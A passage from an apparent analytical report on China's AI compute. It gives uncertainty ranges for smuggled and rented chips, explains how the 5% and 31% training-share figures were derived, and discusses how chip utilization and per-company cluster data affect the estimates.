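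| Smuggled chips | 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e | 55 to 82 |
| Chips rented abroad | 600,000 to 1,800,000 H100e | 51 to 80 |
| Share of the stock used for training | 5% to 31% | 3 to 19 |

The 910B's goodput can't be separated from its MFU, so its combined range appears only in the MFU row.

The share of chips used for training matters most. The 5% is ChinaTalk's training pool of 128,000 H100e divided by its stock of 2.8 million. The 31% is the share needed if each of the five largest companies did one 10²⁶-operation run a year and used another four times as much compute for experiments and post-training. Those five programs would take about 2 billion H800-hours, or 870,000 H100e at ChinaTalk's 2,336 hours per chip.

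Utilization matters much less for the national total than for a single developer that depends on one type of chip, because errors for different chips partly cancel out in the total. The 910C's MFU alone changes the size of the cluster needed by a factor of 2.8, and MFU and goodput together change it by 4.5.

Better counts of smuggled and rented chips would narrow the estimate of the national total but would do little to help estimate the largest training run any one company could attempt. The most useful numbers for that would be how many chips of one type the company can connect in one place and how many tokens a day they process over several weeks. Meituan has come closest to publishing both, but it didn't name the chip or give the exact running time.
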